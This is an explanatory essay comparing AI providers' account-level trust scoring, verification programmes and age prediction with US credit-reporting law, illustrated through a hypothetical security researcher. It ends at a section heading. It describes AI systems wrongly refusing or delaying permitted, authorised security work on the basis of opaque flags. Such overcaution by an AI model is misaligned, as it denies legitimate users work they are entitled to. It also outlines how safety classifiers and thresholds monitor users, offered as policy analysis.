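# When AI systems refuse users on the basis of trust scores: fairness, appeal and the lessons of credit scoring

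## How AI providers score users and what the score changes

AI providers are companies that run large AI models and give people access to them. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, a general assistant, and Codex, an agent that writes and executes code. Anthropic runs the Claude models. All of these models refuse some requests. For a long time, whether they refused depended mostly on the wording of the request, so a question about breaking into a server got much the same answer whoever typed it. Providers now also look at the account, and a person's recent activity, verified identity, apparent age, employer or country can change what a model will do for them.

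A trust score is any per-user record, number, flag count or tier that changes how a provider treats that user's requests. Users may not be able to look it up. A threshold is the level of the score at which the treatment changes. Any threshold produces two kinds of error: false refusals, where the provider refuses or restricts a legitimate user making an allowed request, and missed misuse, where it goes on serving someone who is doing harm.

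Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning attacks. A threshold that restricts 90 of the attackers and 1% of everyone else misses 10 attackers and restricts 999 legitimate users. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers but restrict more legitimate users, and a looser one would do the opposite. The provider needs a better score to reduce both errors at once.

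Lenders have worked with this trade-off for decades. In the United States, credit bureaus collect records of how people borrow and repay. Scoring companies such as FICO turn each record into a credit score, usually between 300 and 850, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Each lender then sets its own cutoffs, and might refuse applicants below one score and charge a higher rate below another. The lender eventually finds out which borrowers failed to pay and can check how well the scores predicted it, whereas an AI provider often never learns whether exploit code ended up in a bug report or in an attack.

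An AI provider can base a refusal on the request or on the user. In a request-level refusal, the provider refuses because of the content of one request, whoever sends it. An account-level restriction limits a user's later requests because of the account's history or attributes, so the provider can refuse an innocuous question because of something the user typed last week. Under a verified access programme, the provider relaxes its refusals for people who prove their identity, employer or purpose.

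Providers have a decent reason to look beyond a single request, which may not reveal the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's first access programme for security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone patching the code or someone planning to exploit it. Some misuse also becomes visible only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes condensing individual interactions into summaries, then analysing the summaries for account-level concerns, such as an automated influence operation in which no single message looks bad.

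People whose honest work resembles an attack are the most exposed to this. Ruth, a hypothetical security researcher who works alone, has written permission from a small company to test its web application for security flaws. Over a few days, she uses Codex on a paid ChatGPT account to probe login forms, analyse crashes and write code that proves a flaw is real.

### Account-level restrictions at OpenAI

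In June 2026 OpenAI described an additional automated check that could run before an answer reached the user. The content of the current request or response could trigger it, and so could a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems had marked as potentially risky. In the second case the check could run on every request the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI also said that once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the checks could apply across both products, so work in Codex might slow down a conversation in ChatGPT. The checks had no fixed end date. They stopped once recent activity no longer met OpenAI's criteria for applying them and a temporary period had run out, but new activity that looked risky could extend that period.

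A few days into her test, Ruth would have seen a notice that her request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time", with an offer to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. If the check had blocked her request, she would have read "This content can't be shown". Because the check could cover every request, even one for help with an invoice could have been delayed. An older notice, still present in some app versions, pointed to the cause: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". From the newer wording, she can't tell whether her sentence or her record set off the check. She could press the thumbs-down button, though OpenAI warned that this would not immediately lift account-level checks. If the system kept blocking clearly authorised work, she could write to support with the exact message, the model, the time and a redacted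 description of the task.

A month later, OpenAI had removed most of that explanation. The July 2026 version of the help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, kept the advice on contacting support but no longer said what triggers the checks, how they spread across products or when they stop. OpenAI may have ended the practice, or it may only have stopped describing it. Its later documents concern other mechanisms, but they make it unlikely that the company has generally stopped treating accounts differently. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra, published that September, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, which can serve defenders and attackers alike, from users it flags as potentially high risk. This goes further than a delay, because the same question from two accounts can now get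 two different answers. The overview gives no criteria for the flag and doesn't mention notifying the user, who presumably sees an ordinary refusal.

OpenAI had already listed "Actor Level Enforcement" and "Trust-based access" among its cybersecurity safeguards in the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model). For GPT-5.6, it named "account-level signals" and "differentiated access", in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-5.6*. Signals can also come from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* lists logins from unexpected places, sudden spikes in use and too many simultaneous sessions, and adds that the alerts may affect access to some features. These checks exist mainly to catch stolen accounts, but a researcher who travels and runs several agents at once could easily trigger them.

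OpenAI is more explicit about its API, through which developers' programs send requests to its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. If suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to those models, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. Customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI does not keep their traffic, also face blocks on individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

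How many people lose access depends on whether the developer sends a `safety_identifier`, a string that stands for one end user of the developer's product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the field but does not require it. It tells developers to create the string by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI does not receive the original. With identifiers, OpenAI can cut off a single user after human review and warnings, but without them the developer's whole organisation may lose access.

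So developers have a strong incentive to tag their users, and intermediaries have made it easy. Vercel's gateway, for example, passes developers' requests on to many models. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, it sends the tag to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in the field each one uses. If a request fails at one provider and the gateway sends it to another, the same tag goes with it. A person can therefore build up a record with a company where they have no account, under a tag they have never seen.

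What happens to Ruth at this stage depends on how she connects. If she uses her own API key, she is an organisation with one member. Her scripts stop with a `cyber_policy` error, and OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they want access back before "the 7-day period" ends. The document gives no other appeal procedure. If she works through another firm's security tool, OpenAI can send notices about an identifier to that firm, and she learns only what the firm chooses to tell her.

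OpenAI treats biology and chemistry users more harshly. It says it first delays a response while it runs extra checks. If an organisation repeatedly hits high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. When an individual end user commits a "high confidence" violation, OpenAI blocks their identifier from its models completely and asks developers to stop them from opening new accounts. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so it has no way to reverse a block made by mistake.

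For ordinary accounts, the more serious measures are warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. OpenAI tells users to look for the reason in the notification they received and offers an appeal link for each type of decision. Human reviewers assess some of these cases. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, OpenAI says that trained staff assess a flagged account in context, including patterns of behaviour over time, and that a ban may extend to the same person's other accounts.

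What the notification contains is another matter. On OpenAI's developer forum, sergeykomlev, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, reports building an export tool for his own company's customer records and receiving an automated Cyber Abuse warning about a day later. By his account, the reply to his appeal named neither the prompt nor the part of the policy involved, and support treated the outcome as final. xiehysh, in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, describes something closer to Ruth's case: OpenAI deactivated a ChatGPT Pro account in June 2026 after the user's team had run vulnerability scans on its own app, then rejected the appeal. (A staff member replied that the matter would continue in the support case.)

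These complaints come from people who want their accounts back or their warnings explained, and outsiders cannot check what they typed, so the complaints are weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong. They are better evidence of what OpenAI tells users. In another thread, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's support staff supports them on this point, saying that "detailed detection information may not always be available". Ruth should expect an email with a category, a link to an appeal form, and possibly a decision without reasons.

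### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Ruth can also try to raise her standing before she has to appeal. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, secure code review and patch validation. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI considers identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, but it does not explain how it combines these factors.

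Individuals can apply only for Blue. At the end of November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but left the standard safeguards in place on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Users need Red to get fewer refusals on those two, and Red is open to approved businesses and enterprises. Because Ruth has no employer to apply through, she could pass every check and still get the public version of the best model.

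Before applicants for Blue can begin identity verification, OpenAI requires them to have an eligible paid plan, turn on an opt-in setting called Advanced Account Security, and have at least one physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The key is a small device that proves the person logging in holds it. A passkey on a phone does not count, nor do two named models of key. Anyone the verification shows to be under 18 is refused, and the programme does not operate in every region. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, an announcement from a company that sells such keys, adds that OpenAI was tightening access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". The Next Web also lists monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions.

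If verification fails, Ruth can try again only when the system offers another attempt. OpenAI states that if her account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind the result.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised ("This was our error") and told those users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Members can also lose approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. They must then fix the setup, repeat the identity check and go through review again.

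Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, reports that models from a single OpenAI family completed anywhere from 1.5% to 95% of one set of security prompts, depending on the model variant and the account's access tier. The range is only a rough indication of the tier's effect, because one of the variants, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was trained to refuse less. Still, a good part of the gap comes from safeguards outside the model that Daybreak Blue removes for approved defenders. OpenAI warns that even approved users may see blocks, temporary limits or a switch to a fallback model.

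### Anthropic's verification programme and bans

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic can respond to that request by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt (text the model receives before the user's message) or by stopping the response. For patterns of violations, it can warn the user or terminate the account. It has also built an option to disable its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

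Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program. An approval email from early September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), shows what a favourable trust score changes for a user. Anthropic told the applicant that it had "adjusted the safeguards" on one organisation, identified by number, and would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) or bug bounty work there by default. The approval did not cover any other organisation the applicant's team might use.

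A month later Anthropic split the single level into three. Under the latest rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability validation. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and is limited to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure, and is limited to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

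Ruth could get Defense Access, which requires a paid plan, a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her work. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. But the job she has been hired to do, an authorised penetration test, falls under the Red Team tier. Testing for a client, unlike bug bounty hunting on her own account, also counts as external use, which needs a separate approval. She could set up a firm and apply through that. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, a recent redacted report or client reference, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. Because Ruth is only one tester, her firm's best hope would be a recent credit, in its own name, for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Anthropic accepts such a credit in place of all those requirements.

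The October 2026 text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the factors Anthropic considers when deciding whether to turn an organisation away: the nature of the organisation's work, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, the legal environment it operates in, whom the work ultimately serves, and the tier it wants. Anthropic said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Several of these factors concern an applicant's surroundings rather than its conduct, so Anthropic might refuse a firm that has done nothing wrong because of the country it operates in. By December the list was no longer on the page. The page still advises unsuccessful applicants to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic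 also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Identity checks are not limited to security work. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a verification prompt when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona, collects the ID and selfie. A blurry photo or an expired document can make the check fail. Users get several tries and then a help form, and Anthropic can look at Persona's records when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic gives only general grounds for bans, such as repeated policy violations, and directs users to an appeal form that its Safeguards team handles.

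Complaints about unexplained bans extend beyond these two companies. In *Banned without warning*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, wrote that he found a terms-of-service suspension when he logged back in. He had sometimes used the service through a third-party program, which may well have caused the suspension, and he said a warning would have helped.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The trust score that affects the most people may be OpenAI's estimate of whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a model that makes this estimate from the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user has stated. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the person talks about. When the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies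 its teen protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play. It also applies them by default when OpenAI lacks confidence or information, so it wrongly refuses more adults but misses fewer teenagers.

The prediction can change, so OpenAI may move an adult's account out of the full version after months of use. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can see the account's age category in the settings and correct it by taking a live selfie or uploading a government ID through Persona, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops running age prediction on the account. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI does not receive them.

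Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The age system does much better than the cybersecurity checks on all three, surely partly because a document can prove a date of birth but not that Ruth means well. Still, access to verification has narrowed since the launch. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By November it was telling them that the availability of verification "varies by account". Adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but others have to check whether they have the option.

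### What the companies have not published

OpenAI refers to thresholds throughout its developer documentation but doesn't say how many flags, over what period, are too many. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its help pages how it weighs one signal against another, or how long an old flag stays on the record. Some of these omissions are defensible, since an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just under it, but they leave Ruth unable to tell whether tomorrow's test will get her account restricted.

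It is also unknown whether any provider keeps a single number for each user. The documented pieces look more like separate records of recent cybersecurity and biology flags, past warnings, access tier and age category. Some of these records may affect others. For example, the factors for Daybreak include "risk considerations", which could include old flags. If so, the warning that led Ruth to apply would count against her application. If OpenAI finds her ineligible, its support staff cannot tell her whether the warning played a part.

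## What credit law gives a person who is turned down

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the United States, also applies for a car loan and the lender turns her down. Again a company has decided that she is too risky based on a record she has never seen, but this time two federal statutes apply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, mostly governs the record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires the lender to give reasons for turning her down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the detailed rules for applying ECOA, which are called Regulation B.

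### Bureaus, furnishers and lenders

Much of what the lender knows about Ruth comes from a credit bureau. According to EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a privacy group's overview, almost every adult American has a file at each of the three national bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. The bureaus get their information from furnishers, such as the bank that issued Ruth's credit card. So the bank can wrongly report a missed payment, a bureau can pass the mistake on in good faith, and the lender can apply sensible criteria to the false record and refuse her. Congress gave furnishers, bureaus and lenders separate duties.

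Credit bureaus used to be much less systematic. Bellovin's lecture slides on the Act, *Case Study*, recount that nineteenth-century bureaus mostly collected gossip about wealthy people, often from servants, such as whether someone gambled or had cut back on dinners. In the 1960s, large computers made it feasible to store data on great numbers of people, which worried legislators.

A bureau can sell Ruth's report only for a purpose that the Act permits, such as deciding on a loan application. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681e. Compliance procedures* requires a company that wants reports to identify itself and certify what it will use them for. The bureau must make a reasonable effort to check both before it supplies a new customer.

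The bureau must also follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This duty concerns the procedures, so a bureau that takes reasonable care but still mixes Ruth's file with a stranger's has not necessarily broken the law.

If Ruth asks to see her file, the bureau must show her everything in it, including the sources, and name everyone who obtained a report on her in the past year (two years for employment reports). But this right does not cover credit scores "or any other risk scores or predictors". She mainly learns her score when a lender uses it against her.

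### The notice Ruth receives

US law requires a company to send an adverse action notice when it denies someone credit or certain other benefits. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681m, anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a credit bureau's report must tell the person. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally up to four. It must also name the bureau, which the person might not otherwise know, and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. Finally, it must tell the person that they have 60 days to get a free copy of the report and can dispute what is in it.

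The Act also covers outcomes short of refusal. If the lender approves Ruth but, because of her report, gives her materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its customers get, it must generally tell her that too. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a notice telling a user that the provider has moved them to a weaker model because of their account's history.

The Act defines a credit score as something used by a "person" who makes or arranges a loan. Its definition of a person, in the text published as the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), includes corporations, so a lending company that lets software decide is still the person using the score. Bellovin wonders whether full automation might create a gap, since a pure AI system is not a person, but this worry seems misplaced.

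Regulation B adds the duty to give reasons. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must tell Ruth its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it can either state its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it must answer within 30 days. A lender can therefore lawfully withhold its reasons until she asks, and the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022) is a template for a refusal that does so. The same duties apply when a lender closes an existing account or singles it out for worse terms.

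The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal reasons for the denial. Under Regulation B, two common answers are insufficient on their own: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she failed to reach the qualifying score. A lender could give the second answer to everyone who fails its scoring system, so Ruth wouldn't learn from it what counted against her, or whether to dispute a false entry, wait a year or try a different lender.

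A scoring system only produces a number, though, so the lender needs some way to get from the number to the reasons. The CFPB's commentary on the rule describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she fell furthest short. One method takes the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other takes the average among all applicants. Suppose the lender requires 180 points and Ruth gets 160:

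| Factor | Ruth's points | Average of those who just passed | Ruth's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 65 | none | 80 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 65 | 35 |
| Time in current work | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 40 | 27 | none | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 182 | 22 | 238 | 78 |

Ruth's biggest problem is the time in her current job under the first method, and the length of her credit history under the second. The lender may use either method, so the "principal reason" it gives her depends partly on whom it compares her with. It also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help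 the applicant.

Here are two letters Ruth might get. The reasons in the adequate one are modeled on a CFPB sample letter for score-based denials, which lists factors such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience".

| Part of the letter | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | We cannot approve your car loan. | We cannot approve your car loan. |
| Reasons | You did not reach the qualifying score on our credit scoring system. | Our principal reasons were your time in current work and the length of your credit history. |
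| Credit score | We considered your credit score. | Your score was 641 on a scale of 300 to 850, as of 3 November. The scoring company's name follows. The main factors lowering it were high card balances and a short credit history. |
| Source | We obtained a credit report. | TransUnion supplied the report (address and telephone number follow). It did not make this decision and cannot explain it. |
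| Rights | You are welcome to apply again. | You have 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and you may dispute any errors with TransUnion. Federal law prohibits discrimination in lending (full statement and name of the enforcing agency follow). |

The adequate letter contains two sets of factors because the scoring company and the lender each scored Ruth. The lender cannot give the factors behind her credit score in place of its own reasons. If she had passed the lender's scoring system and a loan officer had then rejected her, the lender would have to give reasons based on what the officer reviewed. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy as the reason.

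Ruth may also have applied through the car dealer, who sent her details to several lenders. If none of them offers her credit, each must notify her, directly or through the dealer, and a notice from the dealer must name every lender it covers. By contrast, a person using an AI model through another firm's product may never learn which provider refused them.

The two statutes protect Ruth differently when the lender relies only on its own dealings with her, such as missed payments on an earlier loan from the same company. Regulation B still entitles her to the reason for the refusal. But she has no bureau report to request or dispute, because the FCRA's definition of a consumer report excludes a firm's reports of its own transactions and experiences with a customer. This difference matters for AI access because most of the flags that OpenAI describes come from its own record of what a user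 has done.

### The CFPB circulars on complex algorithms

Some lenders use models so complex that they cannot easily tell why an applicant was turned down. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) sets out the agency's view that lenders must give reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use. A lender that cannot identify specific and accurate reasons may not use the model for credit decisions, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Some lenders use a second tool to estimate afterwards which factors mattered. The CFPB noted that such tools only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate.

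The agency's second circular, released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, including "Temporary or irregular employment". A lender with an unusual model might tick the closest box, but the CFPB said that this breaks the law if the box isn't the real reason. If a model rejects Ruth because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do, even if the lender thinks her profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or goods. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces consumer law, alleged that the lender CompuCredit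 had limited customers' credit partly because they used merchants such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, along with guidance on showing people their files, matching records by name alone and investigating disputes. The formal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered 67 documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a summary from a federal office for small businesses, noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

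The legal effect is limited because the circulars were statements of policy and never imposed requirements on lenders. Those requirements come from ECOA and Regulation B. In August 2026, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a denial, even if an applicant might not see how they relate to creditworthiness. An opaque model therefore remains a legal problem for the lender.

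Ruth has lost the agency's public commitment to that reading, and its examples. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, because the commentary accepts a reason as short as "length of residence". That argument has some merit, and a court would have to settle it without the CFPB currently backing the stricter view.

### Disputing an entry

Ruth gets her free report and finds a missed card payment that she actually made on time. She can dispute it with the bureau at no cost, which triggers a reinvestigation, the check that a US credit bureau must make when a consumer disputes an entry. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the steps:

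1. Within five business days, the bureau tells the card company about the dispute and passes on all the relevant information Ruth supplied.
2. The bureau has 30 days from receiving the dispute to finish, and must consider what she sent. It can take up to 15 more days if she sends further relevant information during that time.
3. If the entry turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it.
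4. The bureau sends her the result within five business days of finishing, with a revised report.

The third step favors Ruth because she doesn't have to prove that she paid. The bureau must correct or remove an entry that nobody can verify. It can restore a deleted entry only after the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then tell Ruth within five business days.

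The bureau can end its investigation if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for instance because Ruth gave too little information, but it must tell her why and what is missing. The card company must also investigate disputed information, according to the FTC's summary, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, but it will be checking its own records. If the entry stays, Ruth can add a statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it.

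Winning the dispute doesn't get her the car loan either. At her request, the bureau must notify companies that received the report in the previous six months, but the Act doesn't make the lender reconsider, so she may have to apply again. She also can't use this process to challenge the lender's judgement. If the lender regards self-employed people as poor risks and the file correctly shows that she is self-employed, the bureau has nothing to correct.

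### Damages and *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

Ruth can sue a bureau that breaks the Act. If it was negligent, she can recover her actual losses. If it acted wilfully, she can instead seek between $100 and $1,000 without proving a particular loss, and the court can add punitive damages. Most federal courts have held that individuals can't sue over a missing FCRA adverse action notice, which leaves enforcement to government agencies. Applicants can still sue under ECOA when a lender fails to give reasons.

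In 2021 the Supreme Court made many of these suits harder to bring. The case began in February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife to buy a car. The dealership obtained a TransUnion report on him, which carried an alert that his name matched one on "the OFAC database". OFAC is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, reports that a salesman refused to sell him the car because of the alert. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the couple bought a car that day in his wife's name only.

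Ramirez was not on the list. *Sergio Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a summary of the case by the legal database Midpage, describes how TransUnion's product relied on software that compared only names. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him what looked like a full copy, but it omitted the alert that the lender had seen on his report. A separate letter told him that his name was a potential match, but it left out the required summary of his rights and did not clearly explain how to dispute the match.

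He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar mailings between January and July 2011. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the suit claimed that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, to give people everything in their files, and to include a summary of rights with each disclosure. A jury found the violations wilful and awarded each member of the class nearly $1,000 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which reduced the total to about $40 million, in an opinion that TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

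The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four. Orrick's *Supreme Court limits class standing in FCRA suit* (2021), another law firm's summary, explains that Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that people can seek damages from a private company in federal court only if they have suffered concrete harm, even when the company has broken a statute. For the accuracy claim, the majority found a close historical parallel in defamation, which requires the defendant to have communicated the false statement to someone else. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members of the class to potential creditors, so they could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent reports on them during the period in question, and the majority compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

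In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that only Ramirez had standing (the right to bring the claim) on the two claims about the mailings. The other class members had not shown that the mailings' format harmed them, or even that they had opened the envelopes. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, and ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, reports that the settlement covered only people whose OFAC data had reached a third party.

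The lawyers for the 6,332 had argued that a false terrorist alert exposed them to a serious risk of future harm. The majority replied that a risk of harm that never materialised could not support damages, although a sufficiently imminent risk might justify a court order to prevent the harm. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought it hardly speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell theirs. Her view has some support, since TransUnion had sent reports on about 23% of the class within seven months.

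Under the decision, Ruth might get no damages in federal court for a false entry that no lender has seen. A secret flag at an AI provider is slightly different, because the provider can act on it without sending it to anyone. If the provider refused her because of the flag, Ruth could point to the refusal as her harm, but she would still need to show that the provider had broken a law.

### What these rights presuppose

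The rights to see and dispute a file depend on being able to identify the person's record and check its entries. A bureau can ask the card company whether Ruth's March payment arrived. If OpenAI marks one of her requests as potentially risky, that entry is a judgement, which can't be checked against a payment ledger. Her client's written permission would show that she was authorised to run the test, and that ought to count for a lot, but the flag could still accurately describe how the request looked. She may also be unable to find the record if a developer sent her requests under a scrambled identifier. She has no separate bureau to approach, because the provider creates, stores and acts on the entry.

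Notice rules assume that a decision happens at an identifiable time. Regulation B gives a lender 30 days to send notice, counted from when the application is complete or from when the lender acts against an existing account. Even in lending, it isn't always obvious when a decision has been made. If Ruth asks about a mortgage and the lender explains what terms she could get, she has made an inquiry, but if it evaluates her information and tells her that it wouldn't approve her, it has denied an application and owes her a notice. This scheme would work fairly well for a ban or a failed identity check. It would work badly for a flag that makes a model slightly more cautious on every request, because Ruth might get dozens of affected answers in a day, with no obvious point at which to send a notice.

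To meet the duty to give principal reasons, a company must also be able to separate the factors behind a decision. This could be easier for some AI providers than for lenders. If a provider restricts every account that receives a certain number of cybersecurity flags, the flags are the reason, much like a bankruptcy that triggers an automatic denial of credit. Separating the factors would be harder if a model read months of conversations and produced a single estimate of risk.

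Notice and dispute rights for AI users would also depend heavily on a regulator, as the FCRA's notice duty already does, because few people would sue over a delayed answer or a week without the best model. The regulator would need access to the provider's internal records to tell whether the stated reason for a refusal was the real one, and it would need to stay committed to the issue for longer than the CFPB, which withdrew its circulars.

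## Which laws already protect a refused AI user

Suppose OpenAI's systems have flagged Ruth's penetration test, and for several weeks they delay or refuse requests that they would handle normally for other customers. She wants to see what is on her record, find out why it counts against her, and get a person to reconsider it. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for banks, employers and social networks, so her legal position depends largely on whether the definitions in those laws cover her case. In the United States they mostly don't, but in the EU she has a fairly good claim.

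### Why the FCRA probably misses a provider's own score

ECOA doesn't apply because an AI subscription isn't credit. The FCRA is broader, since it also covers reports for insurance, jobs and some other transactions that a consumer starts. But it regulates consumer reports, which a reporting agency communicates to someone else. A provider that scores its own users and acts on the scores itself doesn't communicate them to anyone else, so they aren't consumer reports.

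Even if OpenAI passed on what it knows about Ruth, the exclusion in the U.S. Code (2011) for a firm's own "transactions or experiences" with a customer would probably apply. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, gives the example of a creditor who calls an account "slow pay" based on its own dealings with the customer. "Flagged for cyber abuse" would be a similar statement. The exclusion also lets companies under common ownership share such information with each other.

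The answer would change if providers pooled their scores, for example if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a shared database of risky users. Under the Act, an organisation is a reporting agency if it regularly assembles information on consumers to supply reports to others, whether for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. The database's operator would probably qualify. If a provider restricted Ruth because of an entry in the database, she would have the same notice and dispute rights as a refused borrower.

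If OpenAI instead told Anthropic directly which accounts it had banned, the exclusion would apply, because OpenAI would be reporting its own experience. But the exclusion would not protect Anthropic if it then forwarded OpenAI's list to Google, because Anthropic would be describing dealings it had no part in.

Scores bought from a vendor are harder to classify. A vendor that only checks whether Ruth's passport is genuine and matches her face is hardly reporting on her character or reputation, but one that sells a risk score built from many companies' records looks much more like a credit bureau, regardless of what its contracts call the product. The provider might still argue that the Act doesn't apply because Ruth was buying a tool for her business and the Act mainly covers people's personal dealings.

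So US law would give Ruth more rights if providers shared their scores than it does while each keeps its own. This has some logic, because a false entry does more damage when every company can see it, though it seems backwards to someone whom a single provider has banned.

### Unfair practices and civil rights

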